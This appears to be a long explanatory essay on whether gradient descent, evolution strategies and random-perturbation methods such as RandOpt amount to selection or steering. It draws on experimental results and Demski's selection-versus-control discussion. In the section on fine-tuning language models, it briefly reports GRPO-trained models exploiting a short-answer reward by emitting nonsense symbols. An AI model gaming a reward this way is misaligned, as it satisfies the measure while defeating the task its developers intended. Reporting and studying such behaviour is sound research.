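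How the rule scales the scores also affects the expected movement along the gradient. With raw scores, this movement is proportional to the slope. Hayes and colleagues describe two common ways to rescale the scores, by rank or by the number of standard deviations from the average. Rescaling by standard deviations makes the expected movement the same on gentle and steep slopes, as in the normalised gradient descent that Whitelam and colleagues obtained with the strict rule.

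Widening the radius doesn't remove these differences. Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss (x² − 1)², with valleys at −1 and 1 and a hump of height 1 at 0. With σ = 0.7, a cloud of variants centred on 0 has an average loss of about 0.74, and one centred on 1 has an average loss of about 2.68. An evolution strategy with many variants and a small learning rate therefore climbs the hump and stays at 0. Best-of-N with 1,000 variants and the same radius usually lands within a few thousandths of −1 or 1. At this radius, widening the search and adding variants makes best-of-N something like global random search, but the evolution strategy still steers, on a smoother surface.

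### Blind and informed variation

The methods that test variants also differ in how they choose them. All the calculations so far assume blind variation.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) restricts the perturbations to a small space built from known descent directions, to get closer to the downhill direction than blind trials do. If this space has 100 dimensions and contains the gradient, thirty trials give a cosine of about 0.48 with the downhill direction, compared with 0.0002 for blind trials in a billion dimensions.

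The gain comes from the information used to choose the space, since reducing the number of dimensions isn't enough to produce it. A randomly chosen 100-dimensional space would contain only a tiny part of the gradient, and thirty trials in it would give a cosine of about 0.00015, slightly worse than blind trials in the full space.

With perfect information, there is no need to test variants. If the search space is a single line along the gradient, only the sign and length of the step remain to be determined, and backpropagation gives the sign too. Gradient descent can therefore be the end point of a sequence in which the variation becomes less and less blind and each stage uses fewer variants, while the radius stays the same.

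### What is left of the scale?

The examples differ along four dimensions that engineers can vary independently: the radius, the number of variants built, the rule for combining their scores, and how blind the variation is. The lasting populations of the previous section add a fifth, whether the variants survive into the next step. A single scale would need a way to convert between all five, such as how many extra variants make up for a smaller radius. No such conversion follows from the mathematics, because adding variants can have opposite effects under different rules for combining scores.

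The methods still form a continuum in a weaker sense. Methods exist at intermediate settings of every dimension, and several of them share a limit. If variation is blind and a method favours the better variants, its average step aligns with the gradient as the radius shrinks, whether it tries one mutant at a time or averages a million. At larger radii, curvature, jumps in the loss and distant valleys affect the methods differently. The radius therefore measures how far the results of trials depend on more than the local slopes, not how much selection occurs.

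One-mutant hill climbing shows the difference most clearly. However small the mutations are, it builds and tests every mutant, then keeps or discards it. Under the strict rule, smaller mutations bring its path closer to that of normalised gradient descent, which makes the method look more like steering, but it then needs more mutants to cover the same distance.

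## What happens when networks are trained by selecting among real perturbed copies?

Researchers long assumed that evolutionary methods would work poorly on networks with more than about 10,000 parameters. In 2017 a team at OpenAI challenged this assumption in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, using an evolution strategy (ES) to train networks with over a million parameters to play Atari games and control simulated robots. These tasks are poorly suited to checking how closely ES follows the gradient, because a game score has no exact gradient for comparison.

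### Does an ES update act like a noisy gradient step?

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on recognising handwritten digits. Each ES update used 10,000 variants of the network, and the updates had only a 3.9% correlation with the minibatch gradient. After 2,000 updates, the ES network still classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly, against 98.69% for a network trained by SGD for the same number of updates.

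To check whether ES was doing anything besides following a noisy gradient, they built a substitute that tests no variants. It takes the exact gradient from backpropagation and adds random noise until the result is only as correlated with the gradient as the ES update is. At a correlation of 3.9%, the noise has to be about 26 times as large as the gradient. On the same sequence of minibatches, the substitute and ES had almost identical accuracy curves, including the small ups and downs. These must have come from the minibatches, because the random noise in the two runs was different.

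This experiment is the best evidence from a real network that selection among built variants can behave like a gradient step. It used a small search radius, σ = 0.002, at which ES should follow the slopes. It compared the two networks' accuracy, not their parameters. The networks learned equally well, but with so much independent noise they must have ended up with different parameters.

Because the substitute takes much less compute than ES, Zhang and colleagues could use it to predict the results of longer runs. After 40,000 updates, a correlation of 4% gave 98.39% accuracy and a correlation of 20% gave 98.99%, close to SGD's 99.11%. In this task, then, a gradient estimate can be mostly noise and still train the network nearly as well as the exact gradient.

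Another experiment tested every variant on its own random sample of the training data, which has no counterpart in a single gradient calculation. Accuracy after 2,000 updates rose from 96.99% to 97.44%, and the learning curve became smoother than that of SGD. This is still compatible with the gradient description, because the 10,000 variants together were tested on far more of the training set than one minibatch contains, so their average was closer to the gradient on the full data.

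### A wider cloud of variants

Zhang and colleagues expected ES to depart from the gradient at larger radii and left that question to a companion paper. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018), by Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley, compared ES with finite differences, which estimate the slopes at a single point by making small changes around it. According to the summary in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), by Qiu, Gan and colleagues, both methods trained a network with nearly 167,000 parameters, and the networks trained with ES lost less performance when their parameters were perturbed. This is because ES improves the average score of many nearby variants, while finite differences improve the score of one model.

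The result shows that the radius can affect which solution a method finds, which is relevant to the continuum. It doesn't distinguish real comparisons from implicit ones, because finite differences also build and test variants.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 variants

Qiu and colleagues applied ES to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Gradient descent had already trained these models on large amounts of text, so ES only had to fine-tune them for a task.

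Each update uses 30 variants. They answer the training questions by always choosing the most probable next token, so sampling adds no randomness and any difference in score comes from the parameters. The method rescales the scores by standard deviations before averaging the perturbations.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning (RL) methods. Both sample answers from a model, choosing each token with some randomness, and use backpropagation to make the rewarded answers more likely. All methods had the same number of evaluations on training questions. Qiu and colleagues tuned the RL settings separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them. The table gives the percentage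 of puzzles each model solved, for six of the seven models. The GRPO results are for 30 sampled answers per question.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
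| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A second task rewarded short answers, whether or not they were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing strings of nonsense symbols, unless training included a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with ES never did this in the experiments, even without such a penalty. At similar rewards (0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO), the ES models' KL divergence from the original model was also about half that of the GRPO models.

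These results measure performance. They don't show whether ES behaves like a gradient step, because the baselines, PPO and GRPO, aren't exact gradient descent either. A count of correct answers has no useful slope, so PPO and GRPO also rely on trials, though they sample different answers from one model instead of testing different models as ES does.

In one of the short-answer runs, σ was 0.001 and the learning rate was 0.0005. By the update formula, each step moves the model only about 9% as far as a typical variant is from it. ES therefore doesn't replace the model with one of the variants it tested, whereas best-of-N would.

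### Why can so few variants be enough?

Earlier experiments with evolution strategies used 10,000 or more variants per step on networks a thousand times smaller. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on only a small number of directions in parameter space, but they leave the question open.

Counting the trials in a whole run, as in the previous section, resolves part of the puzzle. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) considers variants tested in opposite pairs. Suppose a run tests 3,000 pairs in total. It can test 30 pairs before each of 100 updates, or one pair before each of 3,000 updates at a thirtieth of the learning rate. Cho and Han prove that the average movement and the random scatter are the same in both cases, as long as the model stays in a region where the slopes hardly change. On a language model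 with 13 billion parameters, they found nearly the same learning curves at different population sizes.

This is relevant to the equivalence because the same calculation applies to minibatch SGD, where increasing the batch size and learning rate in proportion also leaves both quantities unchanged. But Cho and Han's result requires a continuous score, such as the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

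Counting correct answers creates an additional problem, since the two variants in a pair can tie, in which case the pair provides no information. For a batch of B questions, Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

q ≈ 1/√(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)).

Here p is the fraction of questions that the model answers correctly, and ρ measures how much the two variants overlap in the questions they get right. Ties are rarer with larger batches and more common when the variants behave alike. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 16 school math problems, 19% of pairs of variants tied, close to the predicted 18.6%. With two pairs per update, both tie only about 4% of the time, but training still failed.

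Cho and Han trace the failure to the rescaling of the scores. Suppose that the first variant in each of two pairs scores higher than its opposite, by 1/16 in one pair and by 3/16 in the other. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into −1 and 1. Differences of 0 and 1/16 also become −1 and 1, so the size of an update no longer depends on how much the variants' scores differ. In the first example, the update also moves the model away from the perturbation that helped by 1/16, because its rescaled difference is negative.

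The test of rescaling used two pairs per update, with three model sizes and two tasks. With rescaling, accuracy collapsed toward zero in all six combinations of model and task. Without it, accuracy improved in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on school mathematics. However, both versions used the same learning rate, and from the accuracy and correlation measured for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, I expect rescaling to make the early updates several times larger.

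 A lower learning rate might therefore have prevented the collapse as well.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to Qiu and colleagues' 30 variants. They rescaled the scores of single variants rather than the differences within pairs, and Cho and Han say that their measurements don't show which mechanism matters in that setting. Cho and Han's study does show that the number of variants a method needs depends on how it scores them, so a population of 30 doesn't by itself show how close a method is to selection or to steering.

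### Do ES and reinforcement learning find the same solutions?

Two training methods can produce models that are equally accurate but behave differently. Hayes and colleagues, from the same laboratory as most of Qiu's team, compared models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on mathematics problems using ES or RL. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

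On school mathematics, ES typically caught up with RL at two attempts and led with more. With enough attempts, some of the original models also overtook their RL-trained versions, but none overtook its ES-trained version. After ES training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 56 olympiad problems that it had failed before and failed 15 that it had solved before. After RL training, the corresponding numbers were 33 and 49.

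On more than a quarter of the problems that the RL model no longer solved after training, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The ES models usually spread their attempts over several answers, which gave them a better chance of getting one right.

Hayes and colleagues attribute this to ES pushing the parameters toward flat regions, where small changes do little damage. They measured answers rather than parameters, so they didn't test that explanation directly. For the larger models, they compared ES with RL versions that other groups had trained, so the training recipes may also have differed.

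The study shows that ES and RL can produce different solutions. This doesn't contradict the equivalence between ES and gradient descent, which applies when both use the same loss. Here the losses differ, because RL raises the average reward of answers sampled from one model, while ES raises the average reward across perturbed copies of a model. A gradient method that used the same loss as ES might also preserve the variety of answers.

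### Selecting once and voting

ES combines its variants into one model and then perturbs that model again. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes a procedure, RandOpt, that skips both steps. RandOpt draws up to 5,000 random perturbations of a pretrained language model, scores each variant on a small set of examples, and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. Gan and Isola describe the training phase as essentially best-of-N in parameter space.

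With equal computation for training, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry tasks. Because the variants don't depend on one another, a large cluster can test them in parallel. On 200 processors, RandOpt took 3.2 minutes with 2,000 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model and reached 70% on Countdown.

Gan and Isola explain this by noting that a substantial fraction of the variants around a large pretrained model do better than it on a given task, and that this fraction rises with the size of the model. In the previous section's example with a million parameters, by contrast, none of 1,000 variants came close to beating the current model, because curvature made them all worse. Variants that improve on one task tend to do worse on others. A variant can beat the pretrained model on one task because pretraining lowers the average loss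 over many kinds of text, and the model with the lowest average need not have the lowest loss on any one task.

On some tasks, most perturbations raised accuracy. If accuracy changed only in proportion to the perturbation, exactly half would raise it, because the opposite of every helpful perturbation would be harmful. The trials must therefore have measured something that the slopes alone don't contain, which makes this finding relevant to the continuum.

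The procedure depends heavily on earlier gradient descent. RandOpt achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining and did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters. A small experiment on predicting curves gave a similar result. Random variants of a network pretrained on several types of curve continued a test line in many different ways, some of them close to correct. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed the predictions.

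Some of the improvement was also superficial. RandOpt scored 86.7% on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Fixing the format of answers accounted for 19 percentage points of the gain, and newly correct solutions accounted for 12.3.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote?

Keeping only the single best variant worked much less well than keeping 50. The other methods also improved when Gan and Isola used voting over 50 sampled answers, and on Countdown they all reached about 79%. So comparing RandOpt with a single answer from PPO or GRPO mixes the effect of selection with that of voting.

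In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They reproduced large gains from RandOpt, then found that perturbing a single block of the network's layers recovered much of the gain. They then left every parameter unchanged and perturbed only the logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next token. Each variant had its own list of random numbers, one per possible token, which were added to these scores at every step of every answer. One variant might be slightly more likely to write "therefore", for example. Selection and voting worked as before.

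The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, as percentages of correct answers. The third column gives results for a single model made by averaging the weights of perturbed models. The fifth column gives results for a vote among answers drawn by ordinary random sampling from the original model, with no selection.

| Task | Original model | Averaged weights | Parameter variants, selected, vote | Sampled answers, vote | Logit variants, selected, vote |
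|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3 | 62.0 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |

The parameter variants were selected from 5,000 trials, and the logit variants from 1,000. When both methods had 5,000 trials, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each method did better in three of the other six.

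Sampling and voting explain most of the gain on this model, since the fifth column involves no selection among variants. Selection matters more when the original model is weak. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, sampling and voting reached at most 34.3%, while selected parameter variants reached 37.4%. Voting doesn't help much when most of the answers are wrong, so it helps to remove the worst variants before voting.

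The averaged weights are the closest entry in the table to a single ES step. If the score changed linearly with the weights, averaging a set of perturbations would preserve their average advantage. Yet the averaged model was hardly better than the original on Countdown and slightly worse on both harder mathematics tasks. Either the individual advantages were small, or averaging did not preserve them. ES takes many small steps and tests new variants after each, so it does not rely on one such average.

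Dufour and colleagues show that the gains from RandOpt are weak evidence for useful structure around pretrained weights, because the same gains appear when the weights never change. Their results don't rule out such structure, but RandOpt's accuracy mainly shows how well the method performs. Gan and Isola's measurement of how many nearby variants improve performance on a task doesn't depend on the vote, and it remains the part of their work most relevant to the continuum.

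Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a reason why such variants might be common. They studied LoRA, a method that freezes a network and uses gradient descent to train small additions to its weight matrices. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, keeping only the part of LoRA's effect that was the same for every input preserved 85% of the improvement. Training one constant vector per layer raised average accuracy from 62% to 74.6%, about the same as LoRA's 74.5%.

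They think the original model already has the abilities these tasks need, and that a constant push is enough to bring them out. They argue that this also explains neural thickets, since a random perturbation can supply such a push. The 18-model measurements support this explanation only indirectly, because they are of changes learned by gradient descent. The measurements are relevant to why fine-tuning is easy, but not to whether selection and gradient descent are equivalent.

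### When do real variants stop following the slopes?

Dufour and colleagues also measured how well slopes predict what a perturbed language model does. For each perturbation of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they used the slopes of the logits to predict the new logits, then built the variant and ran it. They found the positions where the variant's most likely next token differed from the original model's, and counted how often the predicted logits showed the same change.

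The slopes reproduced 97.5% of these changes at σ = 0.00025, 89.7% at 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. These measurements show a real network gradually leaving the range in which an implicit comparison can replace a trial. Qiu and colleagues' short-answer runs used radii of 0.001 and 0.0015, where slopes still predict most changes, although for a different model. Gan and Isola measured how common improved variants are at 0.005, where slopes would miss more than half of the changes.

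The task score may not be predictable from its own slopes even when the logits are predictable. A small shift in the logits can change one token early in a solution, which may change the rest of the answer. The number of correct answers can therefore jump even though the logits change smoothly.

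## Is there a sharp test that separates selection from steering?

A mutate-and-select run with tiny mutations follows nearly the same path as normalised gradient descent, so a test that separates selection from steering has to depend on something other than the path. Demski's *Selection vs Control* suggests four such tests, each treating one feature of simulated annealing as the mark of selection. The table applies them to three systems, with "yes" counting towards selection.

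| Test | Gradient descent | Natural selection | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it try options and choose among them? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the feedback perfect? | Only on the full training data | No | Nearly, with a good sensor |
| Are later options independent of earlier choices? | Yes, on fixed data | No | No |
| Does only the final output count? | Usually | No | No |

By this count, gradient descent comes closer to selection than natural selection does.

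### Demski's tests and his counterexamples

The gradient descent column starts with "no" because the update rule doesn't use a new network's measured loss to decide whether to keep it. Annealing does use a new candidate's loss that way, whereas gradient descent ends with whatever network its last step reaches. Gradient descent does build and measure networks. DeepSeek's run produced about 447,000 in succession and measured each one's loss on a minibatch. But a thermostat also takes a room through a succession of temperatures and measures each one, without selecting among them. If engineers save a copy every thousand steps and release the one with the lowest loss on fresh data, they are choosing among about 447 real networks, but the update rule plays no part in that choice.

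Perfect feedback is not a reliable test for separating selection from steering. Demski counts a chess program's search as selection even though the program can only estimate how good a move is, and counts a thermostat as a controller even if its sensor is flawless. The test also fails for gradient descent, because using the whole training set instead of a minibatch of four images removes the sampling error without adding any options to choose from.

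Demski's counterexample to the independence test is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Earlier pulls don't change the odds, so the bandit passes the test. Demski still classes it as a control problem, because the player keeps the result of every pull. Suppose machine A pays out 60% of the time and machine B 50%. A player who pulls B 100 times to learn its odds wins about ten fewer payouts than if they had pulled A. If the pulls were free and only the final choice of machine counted, the player would lose nothing by testing B.

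Whether gradient descent passes the independence test depends on the task. It passes on a fixed data set, but fails when a game-playing program trains against copies of itself, because a network's score then depends on opponents that earlier training steps produced. The update rule can be the same in both cases.

The bandit led Demski to his favorite test, whether people care only about the final result. He pointed out that nobody would want to train a neural network from scratch inside a live website, since visitors would have to put up with its early mistakes. Even a network that started out well could get much worse for a while before improving. On this test, the same code is selection in a laboratory and control on the website, so the test classifies how a procedure is used rather than the procedure itself. Demski's own reason for rejecting the test was that natural selection, which he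 considered obviously a selection process, has no final product, and every generation has to survive.

### A controller inside a search

Demski argued that earlier choices in a local search don't remove later options. Gradient descent considers only small changes to the current network, but every option remains available, and the algorithm restricts itself to a shorter list. He attributed this restriction to a controller inside the search, which picks the option to evaluate next. Each evaluation uses computing time that the program cannot recover, and the controller's target is to find the search's target quickly. Some programs do this elaborately, such as estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a model of where good options lie and use it to choose their next trials.

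In gradient descent, the update rule is the controller. But in an ordinary search, the controller only proposes options, and a surrounding procedure evaluates them and keeps the good ones. Plain gradient descent has no such procedure, because every proposal becomes the next model. Demski's picture fits a training run better when engineers add one, such as DeepSeek's rollback after a spike in the loss.

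Demski gave counterexamples to three of the four tests, but not to the one that asks whether a process tries options and chooses among them. He ended by suggesting that selection and control might be two types of analysis rather than two types of object. People analyse a selection process from outside when they ask how well a trained network handles new cases, because the network then gets one attempt at each case, as a missile does. They analyse a controller from inside when they look for its beliefs, goals and plans and treat its situation as a mathematical problem. Some systems need both kinds of analysis. A chess program is a controller when we ask whether it wins the game and a selector when we look at how it picks a move. Demski added that he was probably still somewhat confused about the subject.

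In a comment, one of the researchers who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* agreed with the suggestion but gave a reason to care about the object too. Given a very different input, a selector should still pick an output that scores well, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The researcher had fairly low confidence in this argument, since a system might behave coherently in many situations without selecting anything.

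### Natural selection scores badly

A commenter on *Selection vs Control* went through Demski's list and concluded that natural selection is a poor example of selection, because it can only modify organisms that already exist. The commenter added that how good an organism is depends on earlier results, since other organisms make up much of its environment, as when trees compete for light. Organisms also have to do well now, rather than at some final stage. The commenter thought natural selection clearly fit the list only in getting direct feedback on each organism. Another commenter disputed even that, calling the feedback far from perfect.

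Demski's remaining hunch doesn't provide a sharp test either. He thought the difference resembled the one between a map and the territory, in that a planner searches among options in its model of the world, while a controller acts on the world itself. But natural selection works directly on living things, without a map, while gradient descent has something like a map, because the training data stand in for the cases the network will process later.

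A definition of selection that excludes natural selection, its best-known example, probably describes something else. Three of the four tests describe features that make offline search software convenient, namely exact scores, a fixed problem and freedom to fail along the way. Natural selection lacks all three and still produces adapted organisms, because some variants leave more descendants than others. We should keep the test it passes, which is whether the process tries options and favours some of them.

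### Is the gradient knowledge of where to go?

Demski had described control as the fallback when testing an option takes too many resources. A commenter who works with mechanical actuators argued the reverse, that people fall back on search when they cannot do control theory. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, for example, a controller can run the heater while the water is too cold, without trying out different sequences of switching it on and off. People search when they cannot tell whether an action is bringing them closer to the goal, as when a cook discovers only at the end that a dish has too much salt.

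By this account gradient descent is control, because the slopes show which small changes lower the loss. But they show much less than the hot tub's owner knows. For the loss ½(x² + 4y²) at (2, 1), the downhill direction is (−2, −4), but the minimum lies in the direction (−2, −1), about 37 degrees away. The slopes also don't show how far to go. Complete knowledge of the formula would make steps unnecessary. Another commenter mentioned an optimizer that differentiates a bowl-shaped function and solves for the point where the slopes vanish. Here that means setting x = 0 and 4y = 0, which gives the answer without trying options or correcting a path.

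Engineers often make up for the missing knowledge by trial. The commenter with the hot tub described recently fixing an overshooting actuator by trying different settings for two minutes, because the calculation would have been tedious. A program can choose the length of a gradient step the same way. From (2, 1), learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give losses of 2.34, 1.06 and 2.5, so the program would keep the model produced with 0.3. It gets the direction of the step from the slopes and chooses the length by selecting among three real models.

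Demski replied that search also needs knowledge. It works best in games like chess, where the rules are perfectly known and nothing is hidden. So the two differ in how they use knowledge, not in how much they use. A chess program uses the rules to evaluate candidate moves, while gradient descent uses the formula for the loss to derive its next step directly. A hill climber could use the same formula to score mutants.

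The difference shows when the knowledge is wrong. If a programming error reverses the sign of every slope, gradient descent at (2, 1) with η = 0.1 moves to (2.2, 1.4), where the loss is 6.34 instead of 4, and the loss keeps rising with further steps. A program that used the same faulty slopes to propose a move, but measured the loss before accepting it, would reject this one. A thermostat mistakenly wired to a cooler has the same weakness as gradient descent and keeps chilling a cold room.

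### Blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed an older test in 1960. He argued that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention, or producing ideas without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. A former collaborator says on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica that Campbell applied the idea to knowledge at every biological, psychological and social level. On Campbell's view, knowledge can at first develop only by trial and error.

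A change can be blind without being random. A program that raises each parameter by 0.001 in turn follows a strict schedule, but the schedule contains no information about which changes will help. A random mutation is also blind, however small it is. At (2, 1) on the same surface, slightly under half of all mutations with σ = 0.01 lower the loss, and the share approaches half as σ shrinks. A gradient step lowers the loss every time if the learning rate is small enough. On average, selected mutations point in the same direction as the gradient step, but their direction comes from selection, whereas the gradient step's direction is set before anything is tested.

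Campbell's point about the origin of knowledge also helps explain when engineers can do without trials. Backpropagation works because somebody wrote the loss as a formula in a program, so engineers can use calculus to find its slopes. When calculus gives no useful slope, as with an Atari score, they go back to trials.

In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) notes that psychologists had argued over Campbell's theory for more than half a century without agreeing. He suspects that neither side had properly defined creativity or blindness. He defines both in terms of how likely a person is to come up with an idea, how useful the idea turns out to be, and how much the person knows about its usefulness beforehand. That knowledge can be partial, so blindness comes in degrees.

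A small calculation shows what happens between the extremes. It models a hill climber that keeps only improvements and whose mutations are so small that only the slopes matter. Shifting every mutation downhill by the same amount gives the climber some advance information. Distances in the table are in units of σ, and a rejected mutation counts as no movement.

| Downhill shift | Mutations that lower the loss | Average downhill move if all are kept | Average downhill move if only improvements are kept | Added by selection |
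|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

With no shift, all of the progress comes from selection. With a shift of 2σ, almost no mutations are rejected, and selection contributes less than 1% of the progress. Very little information about the downhill direction is enough to make selection's contribution small. In a network with a million parameters, a typical mutation has a length of 1,000σ, so a shift of 1σ gives it a cosine of only about 0.001 with the downhill direction. Yet 84% of mutations then lower the loss, and more than 90% of the progress would happen without selection.

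### Instruction and selection in immunology

Immunologists once faced a similar question about antibodies, the molecules that disable foreign substances in the body. The body can make antibodies against an enormous range of these substances, known as antigens. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the antibody takes shape around the antigen, which acts as a template. In 1955 Niels Jerne proposed instead that the body makes antibodies of every possible shape at random, before any antigen arrives. In his account, the body gets rid of those that would attack its own substances, and makes more of those that happen to fit best when an antigen enters.

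In *Selection Type Theories*, Darden and Cain (1989) use this dispute to separate two ways one thing can become adapted to another. In a selective process, the variants exist before they meet the environment, which then favours some of them. In an instructive process, a mechanism uses instructions from the environment to construct the adapted form. It needs no prior set of variants, so it avoids the waste of producing ones that don't fit. Pauling's theory was instructive in this sense, and biologists abandoned it once they understood how cells make proteins. Frank Macfarlane Burnet's revision of Jerne's theory, in which the body selects whole cells and each cell makes one type of antibody, was much more successful.

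A gradient step is instructive by this definition, and in a simple model the training example acts almost literally as a template. Suppose a model predicts a weighted sum of three inputs. On an example with inputs (3, 1, 0), its prediction is 2 too high. With squared error, the slopes for the three weights are 2 × 2 × (3, 1, 0) = (12, 4, 0), so the gradient step subtracts a scaled copy of the example from the weights. With η = 0.01, the weights change by −0.12, −0.04 and 0. A random mutation would also change the third weight, which has no effect on this example, so selection could not favor good changes to it over bad ones. In a deep network, the change to each layer combines the layer's inputs with the errors passed back to it, so the data still shape the change before it is tested.

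A chapter on instruction and selection in *Without Miracles* opens by observing that biologists first explained everything resembling learning as instruction, then replaced each of these theories with a selective one. That record is a reason to be suspicious of instructive theories in biology, where a workable mechanism for the instructions has been hard to find. It is not relevant to gradient descent, whose mechanism is a program anyone can read.

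Darden and Cain's definition omits Campbell's condition that variation be blind. A theory of selection, in their view, can leave out how the variants arise, provided that they exist before selection. A method that draws thirty variants from known descent directions and favours the best is therefore fully selective by their definition, although its variation is only partly blind. Plain gradient descent fails both tests because it has neither blind variation nor a prior set of variants.

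Selection and instruction don't cover every case. Some bacteria start making the enzymes that digest milk sugar when the sugar appears. They already have the necessary genes, and the sugar only switches them on, though biologists at first took this for adaptation. Darden and Cain class this process, called induction, separately because it starts a preset response and creates nothing new. A thermostat belongs in the same category, since its designer fixed the response in advance. Some fine-tuning may also be closer to induction than to instruction, if Gröger and colleagues are right that the pretrained model already has the relevant abilities.

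### Must a variant exist to be selected against?

Darden and Cain derive their general description of selection from natural selection. Individuals in an environment differ in some property, and having the property causes some of them to do better. Their example is the peppered moth. Where soot had darkened the trees, birds caught more of the light moths, and dark moths became more common. If all the moths had been dark to begin with, a biologist could still have correctly predicted that a light moth would fare badly. But no light moth would have died, and selection would not explain why the population was dark.

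The variants that gradient descent implicitly ranks are like the missing light moths. A variant with a higher predicted loss would have done worse, but it never processed any data, so its defects had no effect.

A chess program seems to select among moves, even though the ones it rejects never appear on the board. It represents each move separately and scores it, and the scores determine which move it makes. A variant must therefore at least be an option that the procedure scores, but it apparently doesn't have to exist physically. Gradient descent doesn't meet this condition, because it gives no score to any particular neighbour.

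Steepest coordinate descent, which changes only the parameter with the steepest slope, is closer to chess. At (2, 1), the slopes are 2 for x and 4 for y, so the program lowers only y. It compares one option per parameter and picks the one with the best predicted improvement, without building any of them. Plain gradient descent uses the same two slopes but subtracts a multiple of each from its parameter, so it doesn't have to choose between options.

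A defender of the selection view could object that this puts too much weight on details of the program. A program that finds the slopes by changing one parameter at a time follows the same path as backpropagation, so it may seem arbitrary to say that only the first tries real variants. But the dispute over antibodies suggests that two processes can have the same product without working in the same way. Pauling's template and Jerne's selection could both have led to the same antibody in the blood, but they were different accounts of where it came from, and biologists could find out which was wrong. Even though the one-parameter-at-a-time program tries real variants, it doesn't select any of them. It uses the results as measurements, and the next model is one it never tried.

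Evolution strategies raise the same difficulty, because the next model is a weighted average and every variant disappears. Darden and Cain's description allows for this, since favoured variants don't have to reproduce themselves if something associated with them increases. They consider "amplification" or "reinforcement" as alternatives to reproduction. An evolution strategy actually produces and scores its variants, and the perturbations with better scores contribute more to the next model. Darden and Cain also mention "election" as a possible name for processes with no reproduction at all, which would suit RandOpt, since it tests its variants once and combines the votes of the best 50.

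Selection also requires more than a real difference between variants. Darden and Cain quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of two populations on opposite sides of the universe. If one outreproduces the other, that isn't selection between them, because no common cause acts on both. Similarly, if two laboratories train networks independently and one network ends with a lower loss, there is no selection between the networks until somebody compares them and drops one.

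### Variants inside the network

So far the variants have been whole models, but theories of selection in other fields have used different units. Immunologists had to decide what their units were, and they moved from molecules to cells. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman chose groups of neurons within a single brain. In his theory, many groups can respond to the same signal but differ in their internal connections, and the groups that respond well become stronger.

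A neural network also contains parts that exist before a training step and differ in how useful they are. Suppose a network computes two features, u and v, from its input and predicts au + bv, with a = b = 0.5. The correct answer always equals u, and v is irrelevant. If the features vary independently around zero with variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error, the average loss is ½((a − 1)² + b²). Its slopes are −0.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a gradient step with η = 0.1 raises a to 0.55 and lowers b to 0.45. Further steps bring a closer to 1 and b closer to 0. Both features existed before the step and responded to the data, and the useful one gained influence while the other lost it. This fits Darden and Cain's description, with reinforcement in place of reproduction.

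The fit is good only while the features stay fixed. In most training runs the gradient also changes the parameters that compute u and v, and it can make v useful instead of suppressing it. This part of the process is instructive again. Even a and b change by amounts set by the slopes, with no trial of the new values. One gradient step can therefore favour some existing features and reshape others without selecting among models.

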